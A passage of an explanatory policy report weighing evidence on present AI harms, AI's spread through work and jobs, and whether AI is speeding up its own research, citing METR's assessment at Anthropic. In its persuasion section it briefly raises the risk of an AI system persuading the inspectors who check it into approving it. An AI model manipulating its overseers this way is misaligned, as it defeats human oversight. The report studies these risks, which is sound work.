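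The conversations date from 2023 and 2024. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the opening messages to four newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, though users would still have had few obvious reasons to complain. Opus 4.6 was itself one of the four, and a model may not be good at catching mistakes it would also make.

The 79% figure should be read with caution because most of the conversations contained only one user message, and people seldom write back to complain. In longer conversations the figure was 50%. Not every failure is a harm, and the study counts a dull poem and a wrong drug dose equally. The study is most useful as evidence that complaints and news reports reveal little about the first filter, detection.

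### Chatbots and people in distress

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots respond badly to people in the United States who talk about suicide or self-harm. They first checked the databases, including the OECD monitor, which had 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three cases involving four people were left.

They then made an estimate from company and survey data:

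1. They estimated that weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to all chatbots, this gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. From OpenAI's tests, they estimated that ChatGPT gave a bad reply about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

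That works out to about 2.4 million conversations with a bad reply in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The total rose by two-thirds while the rate fell from 60% to about 33%. Someone who wants to prioritise near-term harms could accurately cite the rising total, and someone defending the companies could accurately cite the falling rate.

These estimates are rough. OpenAI ran its tests on conversations it considered challenging, so ChatGPT may do better in ordinary ones. Other chatbots may respond quite differently, especially the companion apps popular with teenagers.

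The estimate also doesn't measure injuries. If one bad reply in 100,000 contributed to a death, 4 million bad replies would mean 40 deaths in a year. If one in 1,000 did, they would mean 4,000. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth. It is also unclear what would have happened without AI. In an October 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 used AI at least weekly for mental health support. Without it, some would have called a doctor or a friend, and others would have told no one.

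OpenAI's updates offer a way to test this. If the estimates are right, the share of bad replies fell by two-thirds within weeks in August 2025. With users' permission, researchers could link chats to medical records and check whether self-harm among distressed users fell at the same time. A clear fall, relative to a comparison group whose chatbot had not changed, would be evidence that the replies had been injuring people.

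### Discrimination

Discrimination rarely appears in incident databases. Of the 148 incidents in Atherton's batch, 27 were scams, eight concerned decisions by public bodies, and five concerned hiring, pricing or similar economic harms. One of the five was an allegation that Eightfold AI's hiring tools secretly scored job applicants, which counts as one incident regardless of how many applicants there were.

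Audits are a much better source, because auditors can measure the rate of harm directly. Suppose auditors send an employer's screening software 5,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for the name. The software shortlists 20% of applicants with names common among white Americans and 17% of those with names common among Black Americans. The margin of error on that 3-point gap is about 1.5 points, so the gap is probably real. With 500 pairs, the margin would be nearly 5 points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

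The auditors could then give the same applications to human recruiters. If the recruiters' gap was 5 points, replacing them with the software would reduce discrimination, even though the software discriminates. To find the total harm, the auditors would also need to know how many employers use the software, which usually only the vendor can tell them.

Auditors who can see a system's records can find problems that tests with invented names would not reveal. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied software that helped a US hospital choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked Black patients too low, which no patient could have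 noticed from their own case. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Fraud victims often know that they have lost money but may not know whether AI played a part. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* reports that 132 of the AI Incident Database's 2025 entries involved fraud, and that 107 of those used deepfakes to impersonate someone. In one case, a British widow lost about £500,000 to scammers posing as an actor. These cases show how the scams work and how bad they can be, but not how common they are.

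The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, also found that AI-generated scams and intimate images are well documented but that systematic data on their prevalence and severity are still limited. The 2026 edition left out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable models.

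Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out whether deepfake scams were becoming more or less harmful per attempt, but concluded that the evidence was insufficient. Fraudsters do not disclose how many people they target, and people rarely report scams that fail.

Surveys of the general population avoid some of these problems, but they need large samples to measure rare harms. If one adult in 200 had lost money to an AI-assisted scam, a survey of 2,000 people would find about ten victims, and the true rate could then be from about 0.2% to 0.9%. A survey of 20,000 would find about 100 victims and narrow the range to 0.4% to 0.6%.

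Rebecca Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, and 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes. This is evidence that the harm is widespread, and the current figure may be higher, because some victims will not know that the images exist and image generators have improved a lot since the survey. It is also easier to estimate how much of the harm is due to AI for sexual deepfakes than for fraud. Making a convincing fake took skill and time before AI, so few of these images would have existed without it.

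Researchers would need to survey people every year about all their fraud losses, not just those they blame on AI. If total losses stayed flat while AI scams multiplied, fraudsters would probably just be replacing older methods with AI.

### Persuasion on the day and months later

Studies of political persuasion show how much an estimate can depend on what researchers measure. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) paid people in the UK to chat by text with either an AI model or a human trying to change their mind. The human persuaders included debating champions, who had weeks to prepare and could win up to £1,000. AI was more persuasive than every group of humans, beating the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. It also raised much more money for charity than professional canvassers did.

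In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Most of the effect had gone.

The table gives the change compared with people who had chatted with an AI model about something unrelated.

| What the researchers measured | Effect of AI | Effect of human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement straight after one chat | 12.9 points | 7.3 points |
| Agreement five to ten months later | 1.9 points | 0.4 points, too small to tell from zero |
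| Extra given to charity from a £1 bonus, straight after one chat | 21.3p | 6.6p |
| Extra given to charity about four and a half months later | None detectable | None detectable |

The setting also affects how persuasive AI is. Hackenburg and colleagues traced much of AI's advantage to how many factual claims it could fit into a conversation, about 37 when it wrote freely. When it had to write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than they were. The chats lasted a median of 14 minutes, and a chatbot that mentioned a policy only in passing would have much less room for claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot meant to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 policy issues tested.

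Experiments about elections also tend to measure the effect of a single conversation. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a chat of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. In experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. In all these studies, researchers recruited people to take part in the conversation, whereas a campaign would have to find voters willing to do so.

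Exposure therefore matters as much as the size of the effect. If a campaign gets 4% of voters to sit through one persuasive chat that moves each of them by 12.9 points, average opinion shifts by about 0.5 points at first, and the shift is less than 0.1 points several months later. The campaign's chats might not work as well as the paid ones in the experiment. If a company covertly adjusts a chatbot that half of all voters use, and this moves each of those voters by one point, average opinion also shifts by 0.5 points.

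Changing someone's opinion isn't always harmful, since accurate arguments can leave people better informed. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and that people could barely tell them apart.

People who prioritise long-term AI risks have reason to care more about AI's persuasive effect right after a conversation than about what remains of it months later. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that an AI system could persuade the people responsible for checking it. An inspector who is persuaded only briefly could still approve the system.

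### Results that would change the ranking

The two advisers who earlier had to allocate a regulator's spare year of staff time both valued a year's work on present harms at 20 units, while A valued a year's work on catastrophe at 200 and B valued it at 10. If the value of work on present harms is proportional to the amount of harm, new evidence would change A's choice only if it showed that present harms were more than ten times as large as the advisers had thought, and would change B's if it showed that they were less than half as large.

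A tenfold correction is possible. In the capture-recapture example, the two databases listed 320 incidents, and the estimate that separated prominent incidents from obscure ones was 3,380. If A had been counting only the listed incidents, and the missing ones were just as serious, this correction would be just enough to change A's mind. Proof that bad chatbot replies contribute to thousands of deaths a year would be a stronger reason to switch. So would evidence that the effects of AI persuasion add up over years of everyday use, because a long-term advocate would worry about a public that could no longer make sound decisions about AI.

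B's position depends more on what would have happened without AI. If audits found that hiring and lending software discriminates less than the people it replaced, that total fraud losses were flat, and that distressed people did better with a chatbot than with no one to talk to, the estimate of net harm could easily fall by more than half. B should then assign the staff to catastrophic risk, even if B's view of how likely a catastrophe is hasn't changed.

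Advocates who prioritise near-term harms on the basis of rights would accept only part of this. Even if a study found that lending software wrongs fewer people than loan officers did, AlgorithmWatch would still object to the remaining wrongs. But the finding could lead these advocates to ask for a right for each applicant to see and challenge the software's decision, instead of a ban on the software.

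## How fast AI spreads through work and what it does to jobs

How much priority AI policy should give job loss depends partly on how quickly employers adopt capable AI. They may adopt it much more slowly than its capabilities improve.

### Two accounts of what sets the pace

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society. A new model can arrive overnight, but the later stages take as long as people and organisations need to change their habits, workflows and rules.

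Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits of electric power barely showed in productivity statistics. Factories gained much only after their owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests, but its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

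Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the argument in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capability will. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs must still go through clinical trials that take years. They want to know which of these delays reform could shorten, so their view allows for faster change if regulators and employers reorganise.

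Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, calls the opposing camp "the alarmed". It includes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The alarmed argue that AI will soon do most of the tasks in white-collar work, that employers will prefer it because it is cheaper and works around the clock, and that new jobs will not make up for the lost ones. Employers may not need to redesign the workplace for an AI agent that can replace a remote employee, because the agent can take over the employee's accounts and instructions. Firms built around AI from the start can also take customers from firms that adapt slowly.

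Test results from early 2026 support both sides. On tasks that take a person seven hours on average, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at least as good as that of professionals 83% of the time. On freelance projects that take several days, the best system tested by March matched the human standard only 4% of the time. Newer models have come out since. Both tests measure capability, so neither can show how quickly employers will adopt AI.

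The two accounts lead to different predictions for the next few years:

| | If organisations set the pace | If capability sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Many people use AI, but for a small part of their work, and least in medicine and law | AI takes over whole jobs within a few years of being able to do them |
| Output | Large gains on single tasks, small gains in finished products | Finished products catch up as AI takes over checking and coordination |
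| Employment | Slow change, mostly through less hiring | Cuts across many office occupations, including experienced staff |

A modest fall in junior hiring is consistent with both accounts, since employers usually stop hiring before they dismiss people. It may be a serious harm, but it is weak evidence about which account is right.

### How much of the working day AI reaches

In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those hours determine the gain:

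gain in productivity = share of working hours with AI × time saved in those hours

The study behind the figures estimated the productivity gain at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. At that rate, people would have to use AI in 40% of all working hours to raise productivity by 10%. If it saved half the time, 20% of hours would be enough.

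Use has spread since then, and surveys cited by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, put adoption among US workers at close to 50%. The best evidence on what employers contribute comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI could affect strongly. In late 2024, 43% of them had employers who encouraged chatbot use and 6% had employers who banned it. Where the employer had no policy, 41% of workers used chatbots, compared with 93% where the employer encouraged their use, paid for them and gave training. Employers who encourage chatbots may also attract workers who are already keen to use them, so the difference may overstate the effect of encouragement, but it is what Narayanan and Kapoor's account would predict.

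Saving time raises an employer's profit only if the firm then sells more or pays for fewer hours. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and 98% said chatbots had not changed their earnings.

Employers seldom say AI is the main reason for job cuts. An OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries, described in Kurir's *Mladi bez iskustva prvi na udaru*, found that 11% of employers who use AI had cut staff in the past year and 39% had added staff. Of those who cut, 9% (about 1% of all employers who use AI) said AI was the main reason. The 39% figure does not prove that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to buy it. Among employers who had made cuts influenced by AI, 47% said the cuts fell harder on early-career workers, and 9% said the opposite.

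### Programmers write far more code than they release

If organisations slow AI down, the delay should be easiest to see in software, where AI is most advanced and computers log each step of the work.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests per developer, meaning sets of proposed changes to a program that colleagues check before adding them. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

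The company nearly reached its target, but only in the tenth month. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and doubling it took around nine months of use. Developers gained most in newer codebases and hardly at all in old ones. The company set no limit on spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for other firms.

Checking the code became the bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review overtook human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, which suggests that quality did not fall, although they can only undo mistakes that someone has noticed. Either camp could cite this company, because ten months is slow by the standards of the announcement but very fast compared with electrification, and AI had already started to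 take over the checking.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, until the software reached its users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Many developers use AI privately, so those who appear not to use it make a poor comparison group. Instead, they matched each new AI user with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

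With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases (versions that go out to users) by only 30%. Autocomplete alone had raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Better tools therefore led to more releases, but a smaller share of the extra code reached them. New apps multiplied in several app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of the four stores that Demirer and colleagues checked.

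They explain the pattern with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Their estimate for AI-produced work and human effort is 0.25. This means that if code became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, developers would use only about 2.5% more code for each hour of human work. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, both inputs start at 1 and the formula is:

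output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The table shows how output grows if human effort stays the same. The last column uses an elasticity of 2, which would mean that AI easily replaces human effort.

| Amount of code | Extra output, elasticity 0.25 | Extra output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 21% | 46% |
| 2.8 times as much (the 180% rise) | 24% | 79% |
| 10 times as much | 26% | 333% |
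| Unlimited | 26% | Unlimited |

The two accounts of AI's effects disagree about the value of this elasticity. If people still have to review, decide and coordinate, it stays below 1, and more code can raise output only up to a ceiling. If AI can do those tasks too, the elasticity rises above 1 and the ceiling disappears. Economists can re-estimate it for each generation of tools.

Neither study of programmers randomly assigned who used AI. Demirer and colleagues also had little data on software that companies build for their own use, and they warn that the figures may not apply to other kinds of work.

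### Young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, a US payroll processor. They follow 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Software development and customer service rank high.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. This left employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%. Older workers show no comparable gap.

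The gap arose because employers hired fewer young people. Those in the most exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose them, and basic pay hardly changed. About 57% of this age group's jobs were in exposed occupations in 2022, so the shortfall is about 12 jobs for every 100 the group had that year. The group makes up less than a tenth of the workers in the sample, so even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be about 1% of the total, which is why overall employment looks healthy.

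The US central bank also began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. In EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet responded to an earlier version of the payroll study, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit them with the suggestion to test the role of interest rates. Remote work may also have made firms less willing to train beginners, and school closures during the pandemic may have left graduates less prepared.

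To test these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed occupations with less exposed ones that were similar in other ways. The table gives the change in employment for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

| Occupations compared | Difference in percentage points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| All, with no adjustment | −17.9 | ±7.1 |
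| Equally sensitive to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Equally suited to remote work | −15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Similar share of graduates | −9.1 | ±10.4 |
| Similar on all three | −8.0 | ±11.2 |

Interest rates make almost no difference here, but the measure of sensitivity to them comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected offices. A better argument against interest rates as the cause is that the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), which uses US Census Bureau records of employers and workers, attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment to interest rates, but finds no sign that they explain the sudden drop in hiring. It also finds that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in ten quarters in the industries and states most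 exposed to AI.

Education matters more. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, and the margin of error then includes zero. If graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller estimate is the right one. But AI is best at what people learn from books and courses, so graduate jobs may be declining because AI can do them. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the comparison is meant to measure.

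Jobs exposed to AI were also on a different path before ChatGPT. During the pandemic they gained about 13 points on the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then lost that lead by November 2022. They then fell 17 or 18 points behind, which is more than a return to normal would explain.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on whether people hand tasks over to its model Claude or work on them with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, but did not fall significantly where they collaborate. This is the evidence most specific to AI, because interest rates and remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

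A final doubt is whether ADP's sample is representative. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but differ on education, health and public administration, where the government survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing quickly. Some young office workers may have found jobs with employers outside ADP's sample. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey also explain part of the difference.

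### Why other studies find little effect

Humlum and Vestergaard compare people who use chatbots with similar people in the same occupation who don't. An interest-rate rise or a slump in graduate hiring would affect both groups, so the comparison largely removes those effects. They linked their survey to official Danish records up to December 2024 and ruled out average effects on earnings larger than 2%. An earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for hours and early-career jobs. Young people's employment in exposed Danish occupations fell, but firms that adopted AI did not cause the fall.

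Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't can miss job losses. Suppose two firms each employ 100 junior workers. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and needs only 95 juniors, while the other shrinks to 85. The comparison would suggest that AI saved ten jobs, although the two firms have lost 20 between them. Firms may also stop hiring before they adopt AI because they expect it to improve. The Danish data end before agents spread, whereas much of the US gap opened after 2024.

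Results elsewhere also differ. The table uses Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues' *Generative AI* for France, Hernæs for Norway, and HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* for Canada. It takes the findings of Germany's ifo Institute from ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026), and those of the EU agency Eurofound from Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026).

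| Place | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Full-time jobs held by people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations, mid-2022 to early 2026 | Down 14%, while older workers' jobs rose slightly |
| France | Permanent hires of young people since late 2022 | Fell more in exposed occupations, but firms that use AI heavily had similar total employment to others |
| Norway | Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations since October 2022 | No relative fall detected, but the estimate is imprecise |
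| Canada | Hiring rate for ages 15 to 29, 2022 to 2026 | From 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure, and from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs AI could more easily replace |
| EU | Hiring rate, 2022 to 2025 | From 17.9% to 15.9% for ages 15 to 29, and from 10.2% to 8.9% for ages 30 to 49 |

In relative terms, the EU hiring rate fell by 11% for young people and 13% for the older group. The Canadian and EU figures for young people include everyone up to 29, but the US gap is largest among people aged 22 to 25, so the wider age band could hide a similar gap. The age band would not explain why Canadian hiring fell more in jobs that AI can hardly do. Trade disputes, immigration and the end of the post-pandemic boom also affected young people's hiring in Canada.

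Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in US graduate unemployment in summer 2026, when new graduates were applying for jobs. They compared it with earlier summers, older graduates and young people without degrees, and the result held when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. This is compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who hoped to write software and now works in a café counts as employed but is missing from the exposed occupation.

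So the studies often measure different things. Payroll records show fewer young people in certain US jobs, the Danish comparison shows that adopting AI had little direct effect by 2024, and the unemployment figures show that most graduates still find work of some kind. To reconcile these findings, researchers would need to apply the Danish method to data through 2026 from a country where the gap is large.

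### Results that would change priorities

The strongest reason to give job loss a higher priority would be a gap that persists as the same people get older. People who were 22 when ChatGPT came out are about 26 now, and the gap for the 26-to-30 group is about 5 points, with a margin of error of 6.5. It should stay small if young people are just starting their careers late, but grow in 2027 and 2028 if they have missed a step that they can't make up. Researchers could also track their pay, since a graduate who gave up on programming and became a nurse on a similar salary has lost much less than one who is still waiting tables at 28.

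Dismissals of experienced staff in exposed occupations would be a more urgent warning, because far more people hold those jobs and the evidence so far shows no such losses. Job loss should become a lower priority if the gap in national surveys stays much smaller than in ADP's data, or if young people's hiring recovers while employers keep adopting AI. People who accept the same figures could still disagree, as Altman and Dalio do, about what a country owes the minority who lose out.

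The case for preparing for faster change depends more on output. If releases rose in step with commits, people would no longer be holding up the work. Gains in old codebases would also support the case, as would automated review that let through no more faults than human review. Similar results in hospitals or law firms would show that software was not a special case. The clearest evidence would be an elasticity above 1 in Demirer and colleagues' model.

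These measurements can change independently. Software releases could triple while employment held steady because customers wanted more software, which would be a reason to prepare for rapid change without prioritising job loss. Or junior hiring could decline for a decade while organisations remained the bottleneck. Tawil recommends better data, practical training and trials of wage insurance (which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse-paid job), since these would help whichever side is right.

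Slow diffusion is much less reassuring about dangers that need only a few users. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment. But a criminal group can start using a new model without retraining a workforce or asking a regulator, and an AI company can use its own models for research before anyone else has them. Someone who prioritises long-term risks can agree with Kapoor and colleagues that AI will spread slowly through hospitals and law firms and still put those dangers first.

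## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

An AI company that uses its models for research may develop its next models sooner, and those models may then speed up the research again. If this is happening, governments have less time to prepare for dangerous systems than past progress suggests. Suppose a dangerous ability would be four years away at the old pace, and a law requiring companies to test for it would take three years to pass and bring into force, a year before the ability arrived. If progress were 1.9 times as fast, the ability would arrive after about 25 months, 11 months before the law.

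Which problems to take up first therefore depends on how fast AI is advancing as well as how large each problem is. Biased lending software harms applicants until a law stops it, so postponing that law by a year allows another year of harm. Postponing the testing law until after the ability has arrived could make it useless. Someone who agrees about the danger but expects no acceleration can still put lending software first. Faster research would also bring some benefits sooner, including better safety methods, but legislatures would not work any faster.

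### How progress could feed on itself

In full recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs its successor without human help. In a weaker version, people still run the research but AI speeds up their work. In either case, progress keeps accelerating only if AI's contribution grows faster than new ideas get harder to find.

Suppose AI does all of a company's research, and each doubling of its software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. The first doubling takes 12 months. The second needs more research, because the company has already found the easier improvements.

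| Research each doubling needs, compared with the one before | Length of successive doublings |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 2.5 times as much | 12, 15, 18.8 and 23.4 months |

No company could follow the first row forever, since researchers have to test their ideas on a limited supply of chips, but several doublings might happen before the chips ran short. METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, describes a July 2026 paper that models whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

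### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

To tell whether progress has sped up, researchers need a scale that lasts for years. Most benchmarks don't last that long, because models soon score close to 100% and the harder test that replaces the old one has a different scale. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR got round this in 2025 by combining tasks that take people a few seconds with others that take eight hours, and using the human time as a common measure of difficulty.

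METR calculates a model's time horizon in three steps. It records how long skilled people take over each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the curve passes through 50%. In a simplified version, where t is the human time and h is the horizon:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t / h)

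A model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person three hours, 50% of those that take 12 hours and 20% of those that take 48 hours. The model may need only minutes for a 12-hour task, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can work alone.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. METR's *Featured Research* describes a later analysis of nine benchmarks, in fields such as maths, robotics and self-driving, that found broadly similar rates. More recently, horizons have doubled every four months, or grown eightfold a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

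METR has since extended the test, which had too few long tasks for the best models. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the set. Its full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

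### Joining many benchmarks into one index

Another approach is to combine many benchmarks statistically. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe how the research group Epoch AI does this for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The method gives each model a capability (C) and each benchmark a difficulty (D), then chooses the numbers that best reproduce the scores. With a constant for how sharply a benchmark separates models left out, the formula is:

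score = 1 / (1 + e^(D − C))

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a hard one a difficulty of 6, and three successive models have capabilities of 4, 6 and 8. The models score 88%, 98% and nearly 100% on the easy benchmark, so progress seems to be slowing. On the hard one they score 12%, 50% and 88%. The index rises by 2 each time, and it could show this even if the oldest model had never been tested on the hard benchmark, as long as some other model had been tested on both.

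Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb for roughly converting the index into time horizons, in which five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If a company's models gained 10 points in a year, their horizon would become four times as long. At 1.9 times that pace, they would gain 19 points and their horizon would become about 14 times as long. Progress that is "twice as fast" on such a scale therefore makes a much larger difference to what the models can do.

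### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes its access as unprecedented. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, internal surveys, counts of merged code, and data on the computing power it used for training. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, though not on the most sensitive subjects.

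Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's finding that one year had brought as much progress on benchmarks as the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

Much of this was not visible from outside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models METR studied finished training between July and October and were still unreleased. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including such models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

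METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. It judged that AI caused most of the acceleration in October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff said that AI mainly helped people with their research and rarely did it alone, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

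METR also looked for bottlenecks that could stop progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, ideas or chips for experiments. It found no significant ones, but said its view of several had changed as it learned more and it was not confident in its current assessment. Members of the team disagreed about how to interpret the evidence as a whole. Most estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, and METR would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

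### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The implications of this estimate depend on how AI's contribution combines with the other contributions.

If the old rate of progress was 1, the new rate is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If the contributions add, AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to 1.72. If they multiply, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.67 (1.9 to the power 0.8), and the other causes account for a further factor of about 1.14.

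The two answers are close, and uncertainty about the overall rate matters much more. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

| Overall rate | AI's effect alone, if contributions add | AI's effect alone, if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.31 |
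| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 2.34 |

The table assumes that AI's share is 80% in every row. If the true rate is only 1.4, that share may also be too high.

Even a doubling of progress would require AI to speed up the researchers themselves by far more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but was not involved in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

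1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better software. If each supplied half of the old growth, and compute kept growing at the same pace, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.
2. Improving software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments stay the same, the researchers' output has to rise by the square of the improvement, which is four to nine times.
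3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for October 2026 is a tenfold speed-up of researchers.

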